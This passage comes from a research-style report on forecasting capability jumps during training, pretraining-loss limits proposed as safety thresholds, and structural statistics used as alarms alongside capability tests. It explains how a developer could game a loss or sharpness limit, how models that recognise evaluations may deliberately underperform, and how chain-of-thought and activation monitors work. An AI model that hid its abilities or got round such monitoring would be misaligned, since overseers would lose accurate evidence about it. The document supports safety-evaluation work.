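Accurate loss forecasts do not provide accurate transition dates, because a smooth loss curve can hide sudden changes. Forecasts for individual tasks are much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also change with the setup. On one test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell with scale in one study but improved steadily in another.

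Measuring the probabilities a model gives to correct answers, instead of whether it answers correctly, helps small runs predict a large one. Below about 10²¹ training operations, Delphi models score near chance on standard benchmarks, but the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly. Marin therefore forecasts these probabilities and converts them to benchmark scores with a curve fitted to other developers' models. The conversion depends on those models having already learned the task, so it would not work for an ability that no existing model has.

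*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a similar result, in which probability-based measures made several benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the compute. But that work was about choosing between training datasets, which is easier than predicting when an ability will appear.

### Why abilities appear suddenly

Some jumps in performance come from the way researchers score a test. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability 0.7, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. This rises to 35% at 0.9 and 74% at 0.97. Steady progress on each token therefore looks like a jump on the full answer, which disappears under a smoother measure such as per-token accuracy.

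Scoring can't explain every abrupt transition, however. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition with hundreds of random seeds, then tested them on longer numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the task and one that could not. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

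Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, and the share of runs that succeeded then rose gradually as the models grew. A team with only one run per size could easily mistake this gradual rise for a sudden threshold, or miss it.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a larger model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways and trained each resulting copy further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the level of chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored about 25% or higher. This is weaker evidence about new abilities, because the test mostly measured whether the models had relearned the answer format.

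*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a test of repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 and 410 million. Larger models succeeded earlier in training on average, but the timing varied considerably between seeds.

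There was also evidence of a real internal change. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it gave the earlier model most of the improvement. This is encouraging for structural monitoring, although the checkpoints were up to 1,000 steps apart, so the change may not have been instantaneous.

These dates varied with seed and size, while those for induction heads hardly did, possibly because a mechanism's first appearance is easier to date than the point when it becomes strong enough to determine the model's answer. Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy at completing repeated pairs always improved after the heads had begun to form. If this pattern is general, a ladder might predict structural changes better than new abilities. However, the two studies used different tests and only three and ten seeds.

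### Three models of the same size

The timing of transitions in one developer's models may be a poor guide to their timing in another's. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, examined three models of about 1 billion parameters for jumps in subject-verb agreement accuracy and for changes in the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints.

| Model | Tokens at the main changes | Last of these, as a share of training |
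|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million to 4 billion | 1.4% |
| OLMo-1B | 2, 4 and 33 billion | 1.1% |
| BLOOM-1B | 6 and 55 billion | 16% |

A team that had used Pythia-1B to plan its measurements of OLMo-1B would have stopped looking closely long before OLMo-1B's change at 33 billion tokens. The timings for these two models are close when measured as a share of total training, but BLOOM-1B doesn't fit the pattern. The models also differed in much more than size, including their training data, which was multilingual for BLOOM. The comparison therefore shows the risk of relying on timings from a different model, but it doesn't test how well timings carry over between model sizes trained with the same recipe.

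Bayazit and colleagues then used crosscoders to see what had changed. A crosscoder describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features, so researchers can follow a feature through training. The team estimated how much removing each feature would hurt the model's choice of verb at each checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, a detector of plural nouns for people mattered most at 4 billion tokens, while a detector of prepositions mattered almost only at the end of training. The features behind the model's accuracy were still changing even though accuracy had been stable since 4 billion tokens.

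The date of a transition can also depend on how researchers define it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) dates the induction circuit in Pythia-1B at about 6 billion tokens, but Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives about 0.8 billion. Xu required a head's attention to the right token to be at least 50 times its attention elsewhere, a threshold reached well after the first bend. Xu gives 23 billion tokens for OLMo-1B and 20 billion for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion, so its circuit could have formed much earlier.

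How abruptly a transition happens can also differ between models. Xu tracked attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. In OLMo-1B, their share of all heads rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at the next checkpoint, at 264 billion, while in Pythia-1B and OLMoE it rose gradually. Because the OLMo-1B checkpoints are so far apart, the apparent jump may have taken more than 100 billion tokens.

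The order of changes seems more consistent than their timing. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. This held for three architectures and two datasets. A team could therefore treat an early change as a sign that a later one is coming, even if it cannot predict when either will happen.

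### What small runs leave out

In the worked example, the 3-billion-parameter proxy trains on 600 billion tokens, while a 300-billion-parameter model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters trains on 60 trillion. If transitions occur at the same token count in both models, the proxy covers only the first 1% of the large run. Training the proxy for longer would cover more but change the ratio. Matching the runs by loss has a similar problem, because the large model's loss later in its run is lower than any the proxies reach.

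Induction heads do not form at a fixed share of training, so a small proxy run cannot be assumed to cover every transition in a large one. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a single formula to models trained on 1 billion tokens and to Pythia models trained on 300 billion.

A ladder also can't predict when a transition will happen if none of its models goes through it. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) calls emergent abilities an important conceptual challenge for proxy experiments. In the addition task, for example, a ladder of one-layer models would have shown only failures, because those models are below the minimum size. A team would therefore still need regular readings outside the predicted windows.

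Some effects of a recipe may also change with scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations and found that better data since 2019 had cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better model designs. They suspect that data quality matters less in large models, which have more spare capacity. They also point out that gradients can explode or vanish as models and runs grow, so a large run may have faults that did not appear in its proxies.

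Even a correct prediction of when a transition will happen would not identify which components to watch, because a model of another size has different heads. Some early heads in Xu's induction circuits also lost the role and others took it over, so only about a third of the heads in the newly formed or final circuits were in both.

Developers also change recipes during a run. Marin started its 8-billion-parameter model without fully knowing the best recipe, and a ladder of small models trained on the original plan cannot predict the effects of later decisions. The team could retrain the small models with each change before applying it to the large one. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* does something similar for loss, using small runs to predict the result of switching the data partway through. Its predictions get worse without the largest of these runs, which take the most compute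 to repeat, and the fit eventually fails as more are removed. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a proxy a tenth the size of the target takes 1% of its compute, about as much as the three routine monitoring statistics combined.

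## Pretraining loss as a basis for safety limits

Any structural statistic has to be compared with the pretraining loss, which a developer can measure with one forward pass over held-out text and forecast from small runs. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers use the loss to limit training until safety research catches up, and Anthropic replied in December. Many objections to this idea apply to any limit based on a training measurement, including a structural statistic.

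### Log-perplexity and its units

The loss is also called log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model gave the actual next token a geometric mean probability of one half. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that log-perplexity measures prediction, not success at tasks, but still correlates well with how models seem to perform in practice.

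OpenAI measured its models on held-out code from its own codebase, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main results.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model or expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing major results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities |

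Small differences in loss add up because they apply to every token. A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about 10 billion times more probable under the model.

These values are not directly comparable with another company's, because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole file, with a total loss of 910 nats. If the first model splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the second splits it into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.91 and 0.70, although the second model predicts the file no better.

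*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raised this problem on the day OpenAI published its proposal. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. They seem right, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens gives the two models in the example the same value.

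A tokenizer change can also distort a single company's curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its values for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, so it usually splits a text into fewer tokens, with a higher loss per token. An uncorrected curve would therefore understate the progress at that point.

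Loss also depends on the text used to measure it, so the same model gets different values on code and on novels. Other companies cannot test their models on OpenAI's private code, so a common limit would need a shared test set that no company had trained on. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily.

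### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity as a shared metric on which developers could build safety standards. Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then agree on further limits. Pachocki's example of a milestone, as quoted by Davidmanheim, is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

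One reason to link that kind of monitoring to pretraining is that a fall in loss may make a model more capable while leaving less of its thinking for a monitor to read. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026) reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because models with better pretraining had become much smarter even without written reasoning.

Larsen and colleagues point out that a limit on pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because loss is a concrete number. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a staff member of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, who prefers loss to compute for this reason.

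Pachocki also named four problems, which Larsen and colleagues list. Companies are hard to compare, a loss value isn't tied to evaluations that people could act on, progress also happens outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Even a perfect model could not predict every token, so the loss has a floor above zero, and a fall of 0.02 near that floor may mean much more than the same fall far above it.

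### The acceleration in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

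This difference affects how soon a developer would reach any limit. At the new rate, a developer starting from 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months and 0.68 in about six, compared with roughly three years at the old rate.

The slow early trend also hides a long period with almost no change. A fall of 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 totals 0.07 to 0.09, about the same as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Don't Worry About the Vase likewise finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, with the improvement starting at GPT-5.3.

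One explanation for the break is a backlog of research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then used its spare compute for a few larger runs. gw does not claim to know this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

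Anthropic's data give this account some support. Techkoll, citing METR's update, reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that had kept improving its pretraining would have a smaller backlog to release. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should level off once the backlog runs out. Pachocki instead thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news.

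The break could also be a measurement artefact, a possibility Toby Ord raised. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A related criticism is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured open models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and found that the three sets of values correlated strongly. This weakens the criticism in general but can't rule out a problem with one company's private code.

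### When loss and ability move separately

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score, nor METR's own index shows a matching break in early 2026. In a note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested an explanation. Models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance between lower loss and better use of output tokens may have shifted over time in OpenAI's models. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its research reports.

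The opposite mismatch appeared in 2024. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models came out that September, the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argues that only OpenAI sped up then, and that Anthropic did so in late 2025. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for most of 2024 and 2025, so a limit based on loss would hardly have registered the arrival of reasoning models.

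Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this issue when he replied to OpenAI with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but as the basis for a limit it has three drawbacks that a complete regime would need to mitigate. The drawback most relevant to structural monitoring is that, as Kaplan writes according to Techkoll, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities, including ECI scores, with almost no change in loss.

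This gap is serious because Kaplan aims to keep recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) from happening without human oversight. Reinforcement learning teaches models to write code and solve science problems, the skills required for automated AI research.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) made a similar point about laws that rely on the scale of pretraining. The 2026 losses contradict Caputo's suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but the worry that companies can get large gains outside pretraining applies equally to a loss limit.

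Ivanov estimated the size of those gains using data on 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model, after correcting for tokenizers. It fit well (R² of 0.90). At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% range of 35% to 75%).

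If the result carried over to the leading companies, two years under a loss limit would produce about as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov is unsure that it would. Companies facing a limit would probably move staff and compute into post-training, which would make progress faster than estimated. But open-weight developers may owe part of their gains to training on the outputs of stronger closed models, and a limit on those models would slow those gains.

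### Gaming and unused progress

A company could also make its loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur.

A milder trick would get past a limit. Suppose a company mixes 5% of uniform random guessing into every prediction. The probability of the right token then falls by at most a twentieth, which adds at most −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051 to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.68 would then score about 0.73, above a limit of 0.70, but its ranking of possible next tokens would stay the same.

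Auditors who read the code would catch this easily. Larsen and colleagues suggest that they also inspect the training data and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. Cases with a legitimate explanation are harder. A company might switch to predicting several tokens at once, redesign its tokenizer, or use data that worsens the model's perplexity in a way that further training cannot easily undo. In a comment on the forum post, Davidmanheim argues that loss is still harder to game than most other plausible metrics, which seems right when the other metric is a capability test that a model can deliberately fail.

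A loss limit could also let unused progress build up, because researchers could keep finding better training methods while the limit stopped their company from using them in a large run. If the company later broke the limit, or the limit was lifted, its models could improve very quickly. Others could steal the methods too. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. They still favour a loss limit on its own, with a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but think other ways of slowing AI progress would work better.

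### Would a structural statistic do better?

A possible advantage of structural statistics is that they could cover reinforcement learning. The estimators need only a checkpoint and some function to measure, so a team could keep using them after pretraining. The method that Ji and colleagues applied to Pythia-1B looks suitable because it uses changes in the model's own predictions instead of the next-token loss. If reinforcement learning reorganised a model while its loss stayed level, this method might detect the change.

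But the evidence for these statistics comes mostly from pretraining and very small networks. Reinforcement learning also changes the data and the learning rate, and both can change the statistics without any new mechanism forming in the model. A team would need to show that a statistic tracked the large capability gains that did not show up in the loss. The team could start by comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

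The LLC and sharpness would be much harder to compare between companies than loss. Measuring loss per character on a shared test set corrects for most of the differences in how companies measure it. No equivalent correction exists for the LLC, whose estimates depend on the sampler's settings, or for sharpness, which depends on each company's learning rate and batch size.

Structural statistics are also easier to game than the loss, because a developer can change some of them without affecting the model's predictions, while hiding a low loss requires distorting those predictions. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, with a loss of (w₁w₂ − 1)². When both weights are 1, the loss is zero and the sharpness is 4. When w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1, the model computes the same function, but the sharpness is about 200. Attention heads contain pairs of matrices that a developer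 could rescale in the same way. The true LLC is ½ at both points, but the usual sampler adds equal noise to every weight, so its estimate could still change.

A company could also lower the sharpness for good reasons. Watts and colleagues did so to reduce forgetting, and this did not make their model less capable.

Setting a limit also requires knowing which direction of change is concerning and what value to choose. Lower loss generally means a better base model, and Pachocki could choose the range of 0.68 to 0.70 by extrapolating from earlier models. That range is still only a rough guide, because Pachocki does not know what capabilities will appear within it. Higher sharpness may just mean that the learning rate has fallen. For the LLC, nobody has a series of frontier models with known values and abilities from which to choose a limit.

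Structural readings are more promising for detecting changes that a smooth loss curve hides, but they must first contain information the loss does not. The sampler's estimate for the whole of Pythia-1B failed this test because it was almost a mirror image of the loss curve. The Fisher trace passed, since its changes still tracked changes in components' causal effects after Ji and colleagues controlled for loss. A developer could therefore use the Fisher trace within one run to decide when to examine the model more closely, without agreeing on a common value with anyone else.

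A curvature measurement would not meet the milestone in Pachocki's proposal, because a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring would have to reveal misaligned aims or reasoning, and a change in curvature gives no information about either. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki suggests training monitors with direct access to a network's internals, which differs from measuring the loss surface.

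## Combining structural statistics with capability tests during training

After a structural alarm, developers still need a capability evaluation, which tests the model's outputs, to find out what the model has become able to do. Developers already run such tests, and structural readings might help them decide when to test and how far to trust the results.

### Testing an unfinished model

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining can continue a text but has not learned to follow instructions. Given a question with no examples, it may respond with more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. Few-shot testing puts several solved examples before the question, so a correct answer becomes the natural continuation.

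Some abilities show up only once the model has learned the format of a task. A team can fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on a small set of examples, test the copy and discard it. A large improvement after very little training suggests that the model already had most of the ability. The longer the fine-tuning lasts, the harder it is to tell whether it brought out an existing ability or taught a new one.

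A checkpoint saved while the learning rate is high usually scores lower than it would after the rate has decayed. To estimate what the finished model could do, the team can train a copy with a falling learning rate before testing it, but this takes far more compute. The table is based on batches of 25 million tokens, 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each, and a decay phase as long as one of OLMo-2 7B's mid-training runs.

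| Test | Compute, in training steps | Overhead at one test per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot questions | 0.13 | 0.013% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, then the questions | 4.1 | 0.4% |
| Decay over 50 billion tokens, then both of the above | 2,004 | 200% |

These figures leave out the extra time needed to generate long answers, and the staff.

Training continues after each test, so developers also need a safety buffer. They set the score that triggers action below the level they consider dangerous, and the gap should cover any progress before the next test. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a rule, since dropped, that called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods). The first version of the policy also called for a sixfold buffer.

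Applied within a single run of a million steps, a fourfold rule would put the last two tests at about step 250,000 and at the end. A buffer can cover a gap that long only if abilities grow fairly steadily. In a review from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later. A structural trigger would help most if an ability improved suddenly in the middle of a long gap.

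### When developers test now

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These are publishing deadlines, and Anthropic may test more often than it reports. The policy sets no testing interval measured in training compute and contains no trigger based on structural statistics.

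Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties the main assessment to the first external deployment of a new frontier model. For later versions, Google reviews various checkpoints when a post-training run finishes, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. If it finds a material gain that could undermine the earlier safety judgement, it does another full assessment. Google also sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. These can draw on evaluations, expert opinion and "other sources of information", which could include structural alarms, although the framework's account of risk assessment does not mention them.

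OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, requires evaluations before deployment and says that risk assessment "may" also take place during development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists alignment testing under internal deployment and the containment of models under research.

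OpenAI uses one kind of internal signal as a trigger for further investigation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and for evaluations that involve tools, once a model is capable enough. The classifiers are designed to detect concerning behaviour, such as unauthorised access, rather than changes in the model's organisation. But a structural monitor would work on the same principle, using a reading that takes little compute to determine where to run one that takes more. OpenAI puts the whole system's overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, so a developer that values an internal signal may accept much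 more overhead than structural readings would add.

### How the two kinds of evidence compare

| | Structural statistic | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Often several readings, to confirm that a change lasts | None once the test is complete, but gains between tests go unseen |
| Compute per reading | 0.1 to 6 training steps for most whole-model statistics | 0.1 to 2,000 training steps |
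| Specificity | Low: something changed | High: the model can do this task |
| Depends on elicitation | No, but depends on the text used | Heavily |
| Model that recognises tests | Hard to mislead on ordinary text | Can underperform deliberately |

Even experienced teams can elicit a model's capabilities poorly. Anthropic found that some of its early evaluations had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, which takes the best of several answers. OpenAI treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Even good elicitation can leave doubt about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic cited its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reported increasing difficulty in ruling out with confidence that a model had reached the company's threshold for automated AI research. Ruling this out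 required more subjective judgement than Anthropic wanted.

Structural statistics can be measured without eliciting the model's capabilities, but someone still has to choose the text to measure them on. In Pythia-1B, that choice greatly affected how well the statistics matched causal effects.

Models that recognise tests are a growing concern. The lowest of OpenAI's three risk tiers for loss of control already includes a model that can, if prompted, understand that it is being evaluated, and that may subtly underperform when told to. According to 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September guidelines also call for tracking whether a model notices a test and changes its behaviour. A structural statistic measured on ordinary held-out text gives the model no sign that anyone is assessing it.

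That advantage is probably small during pretraining, before the model is trained to pursue goals, and larger during reinforcement learning. The statistic can detect a mechanism as it forms, but it may show no change if the model already had an ability before the first reading and has hidden it ever since.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a team takes 1,000 readings, and 1% of the intervals between them contain a capability gain large enough to affect a safety decision. Suppose also that the statistic detects 80% of these gains and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other intervals. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for a frontier model.

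Ten intervals contain a gain, and 8 of them set off an alarm. The other 990 set off 49.5 false alarms on average. The probability that an alarm marks a real gain is therefore

8 / (8 + 49.5) ≈ 14%

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate) = 1/99 × 16

The next table varies the assumptions.

| Intervals with a gain | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 readings | Chance of a gain after an alarm | Chance of a gain without one |
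|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 58 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 59 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 40% | 5% | 54 | 7% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 18 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.1% | 9 | 89% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 206 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 88 | 46% | 1.1% |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% more than triples the probability that an alarm corresponds to a real gain, while a better detection rate hardly changes it. The share of intervals with a gain matters about as much as the false alarm rate, and is the number a team is least likely to know.

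Halting training makes little sense when an alarm has only a 14% chance of reflecting a real gain. If every alarm stopped training for a day, a 37-day run would stand idle for another 58 days, mostly because of false alarms. A further test is much easier to justify. Suppose the test detects 90% of real gains, gives a false positive 2% of the time, and makes errors independent of the statistic's. After an alarm, a positive result raises the probability of a gain from 14% to 88%, and a negative result lowers it to about 1.6%. Without the alarm, a positive result would raise the probability to only 31%.

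OpenAI recently followed a weak signal with stronger tests. On 7 August 2026, it determined from preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking ability. It added monitoring immediately and ran more evaluations. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold for critical ability. Unlike a structural alarm, however, the early evidence concerned a specific ability.

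### Three ways to combine them

The simplest combination is to keep the fixed schedule of capability tests and add a test whenever a structural statistic triggers an alarm. If alarms replaced the schedule, 2 of the 10 gains in the example would go untested.

Testing only after alarms saves the most compute when the tests are the most thorough. Running the 2,004-step test at every reading would take twice as much compute as the training run. Running it only after alarms would take 11.5% as much, or 3.6% if the false-alarm rate were 1%. A sensible team would run the 4-step test after each alarm and use the 2,004-step test only when the short one gave an unclear or worrying result. Running the 4-step test for all 58 alarms takes about 0.02% of the training run's compute.

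Structural statistics could also flag checkpoints whose test results look too stable. If the statistics shift clearly while every score stays level, the tests may be too hard or too easy to show a gain, the elicitation may have failed, or the model may be underperforming on purpose. The team could fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on the suspect tasks and see whether its scores jump.

Most such flags would probably be false alarms, because it seems normal for a model to reorganise internally while its ability stays constant, as Pythia-1B did for bracket matching and verb agreement. The statistic therefore needs to be specific enough to show which kind of text the change affects, as susceptibilities might be, so that the team can choose which tasks to elicit again.

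The third combination uses capability tests to calibrate the structural alarms. After a run, the team marks each interval by whether thorough tests found a gain, then calculates how often each statistic raised an alarm in intervals with and without one. One run would give a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate. With about 50 false alarms in 990 intervals, the 95% range is roughly 4% to 6.5%, if the intervals are independent. The detection rate would remain very uncertain, since 8 detections out of 10 give a range of 44% to 97%. Fortunately, the false-alarm rate matters more for interpreting an alarm. The detection rate matters if the team wants to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that there was no gain.

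Calibrating structural statistics against capability tests is partly circular. A statistic chosen because it agrees with the tests will be good at predicting gains that the tests can already find, but it may be no better than chance at predicting gains in abilities that nobody tested. Those untested abilities are the best reason to use structural statistics alongside the tests.

### The case against structural triggers

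If a team tests capabilities often, it may not need structural statistics to trigger the tests. A team could run the few-shot suite about 47 times with the compute needed for one local learning coefficient (LLC) estimate, and even the short fine-tuning test uses less compute than one LLC estimate. A team that has a low-compute test for an ability has no reason to wait for a structural statistic to change before running it.

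Much of the progress also comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, as Kaplan pointed out. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* noted in April 2025 that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs. OpenAI responded with automated evaluations it could run more often. A monitor that stopped at the end of pretraining would miss these gains.

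An unfinished model also has no users, so a developer might lose little by discovering an ability only after pretraining. The main exception is theft, because the weights need protection as soon as they are dangerous. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for systems that reach its Critical level, and a mid-run warning would give it more time to prepare them.

Defenders of structural triggers can answer that frequent tests are not always good tests. Anthropic used to assess its models every three months and found that this led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thoroughness and better methods. It lengthened the interval to six months in 2024 and later stopped using a fixed interval. Automation has surely eased that problem, but not for every kind of test. OpenAI still checks its automated results against red-teaming by human experts and resource-intensive evaluations by third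 parties, neither of which a developer could repeat every 1,000 steps.

Tests also cover only what someone has thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing evaluations had missed and that staff noticed while using a long-running model internally. This is good evidence that tests leave gaps, but no evidence that a structural statistic would have detected these failures. They appeared while a trained model worked on long tasks, and may not have involved any sudden change during training.

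A team can apply the same estimators during reinforcement learning, but has no evidence yet that they would track the gains. The trigger looks redundant for any ability with a reliable test that takes few resources to run. Its value for unforeseen abilities and for tests that take many resources depends on error rates that researchers could measure.

### An experiment that would decide

The experiment needs capability gains whose timing the researchers control. They could train several models of about a billion parameters and, at randomly chosen steps, start adding data that teaches an artificial skill, such as a made-up cipher. New data can shift the structural statistics even if the model doesn't learn the skill, so at other steps they would add similar text with the answers shuffled to prevent that learning. They would test each skill separately at every checkpoint to find when the model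 actually gained it.

Three teams that did not know these dates would then each spend the same amount of compute looking for the gains. One would run thorough tests at even intervals, the second after structural alarms, and the third after unexpected changes in the loss or in scores on a low-compute test suite. The thorough tests would include the artificial skills among many others, while the low-compute suite would leave them out. The second team's structural readings would count toward its compute budget. An outside group could keep the dates secret, perhaps one of the assessors to which OpenAI began giving on-site access under its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

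The researchers would need about 40 gains per team to have an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 80% from one of 50%. They could get these from several small runs, each with many skills. If the second team found no more gains than the other two, and found them no sooner, developers would do better to use the compute for more tests. If it found more gains or found them sooner, the researchers should repeat the experiment during reinforcement learning before anyone relied on the trigger there.

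## Who would act on an alarm and what they could do

Training teams already have routines for responding to alarms during large runs. Hardware faults are common on large clusters, and software usually responds by restarting the run from a checkpoint. Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss, more often need an engineer's judgement.

### Responses to training faults

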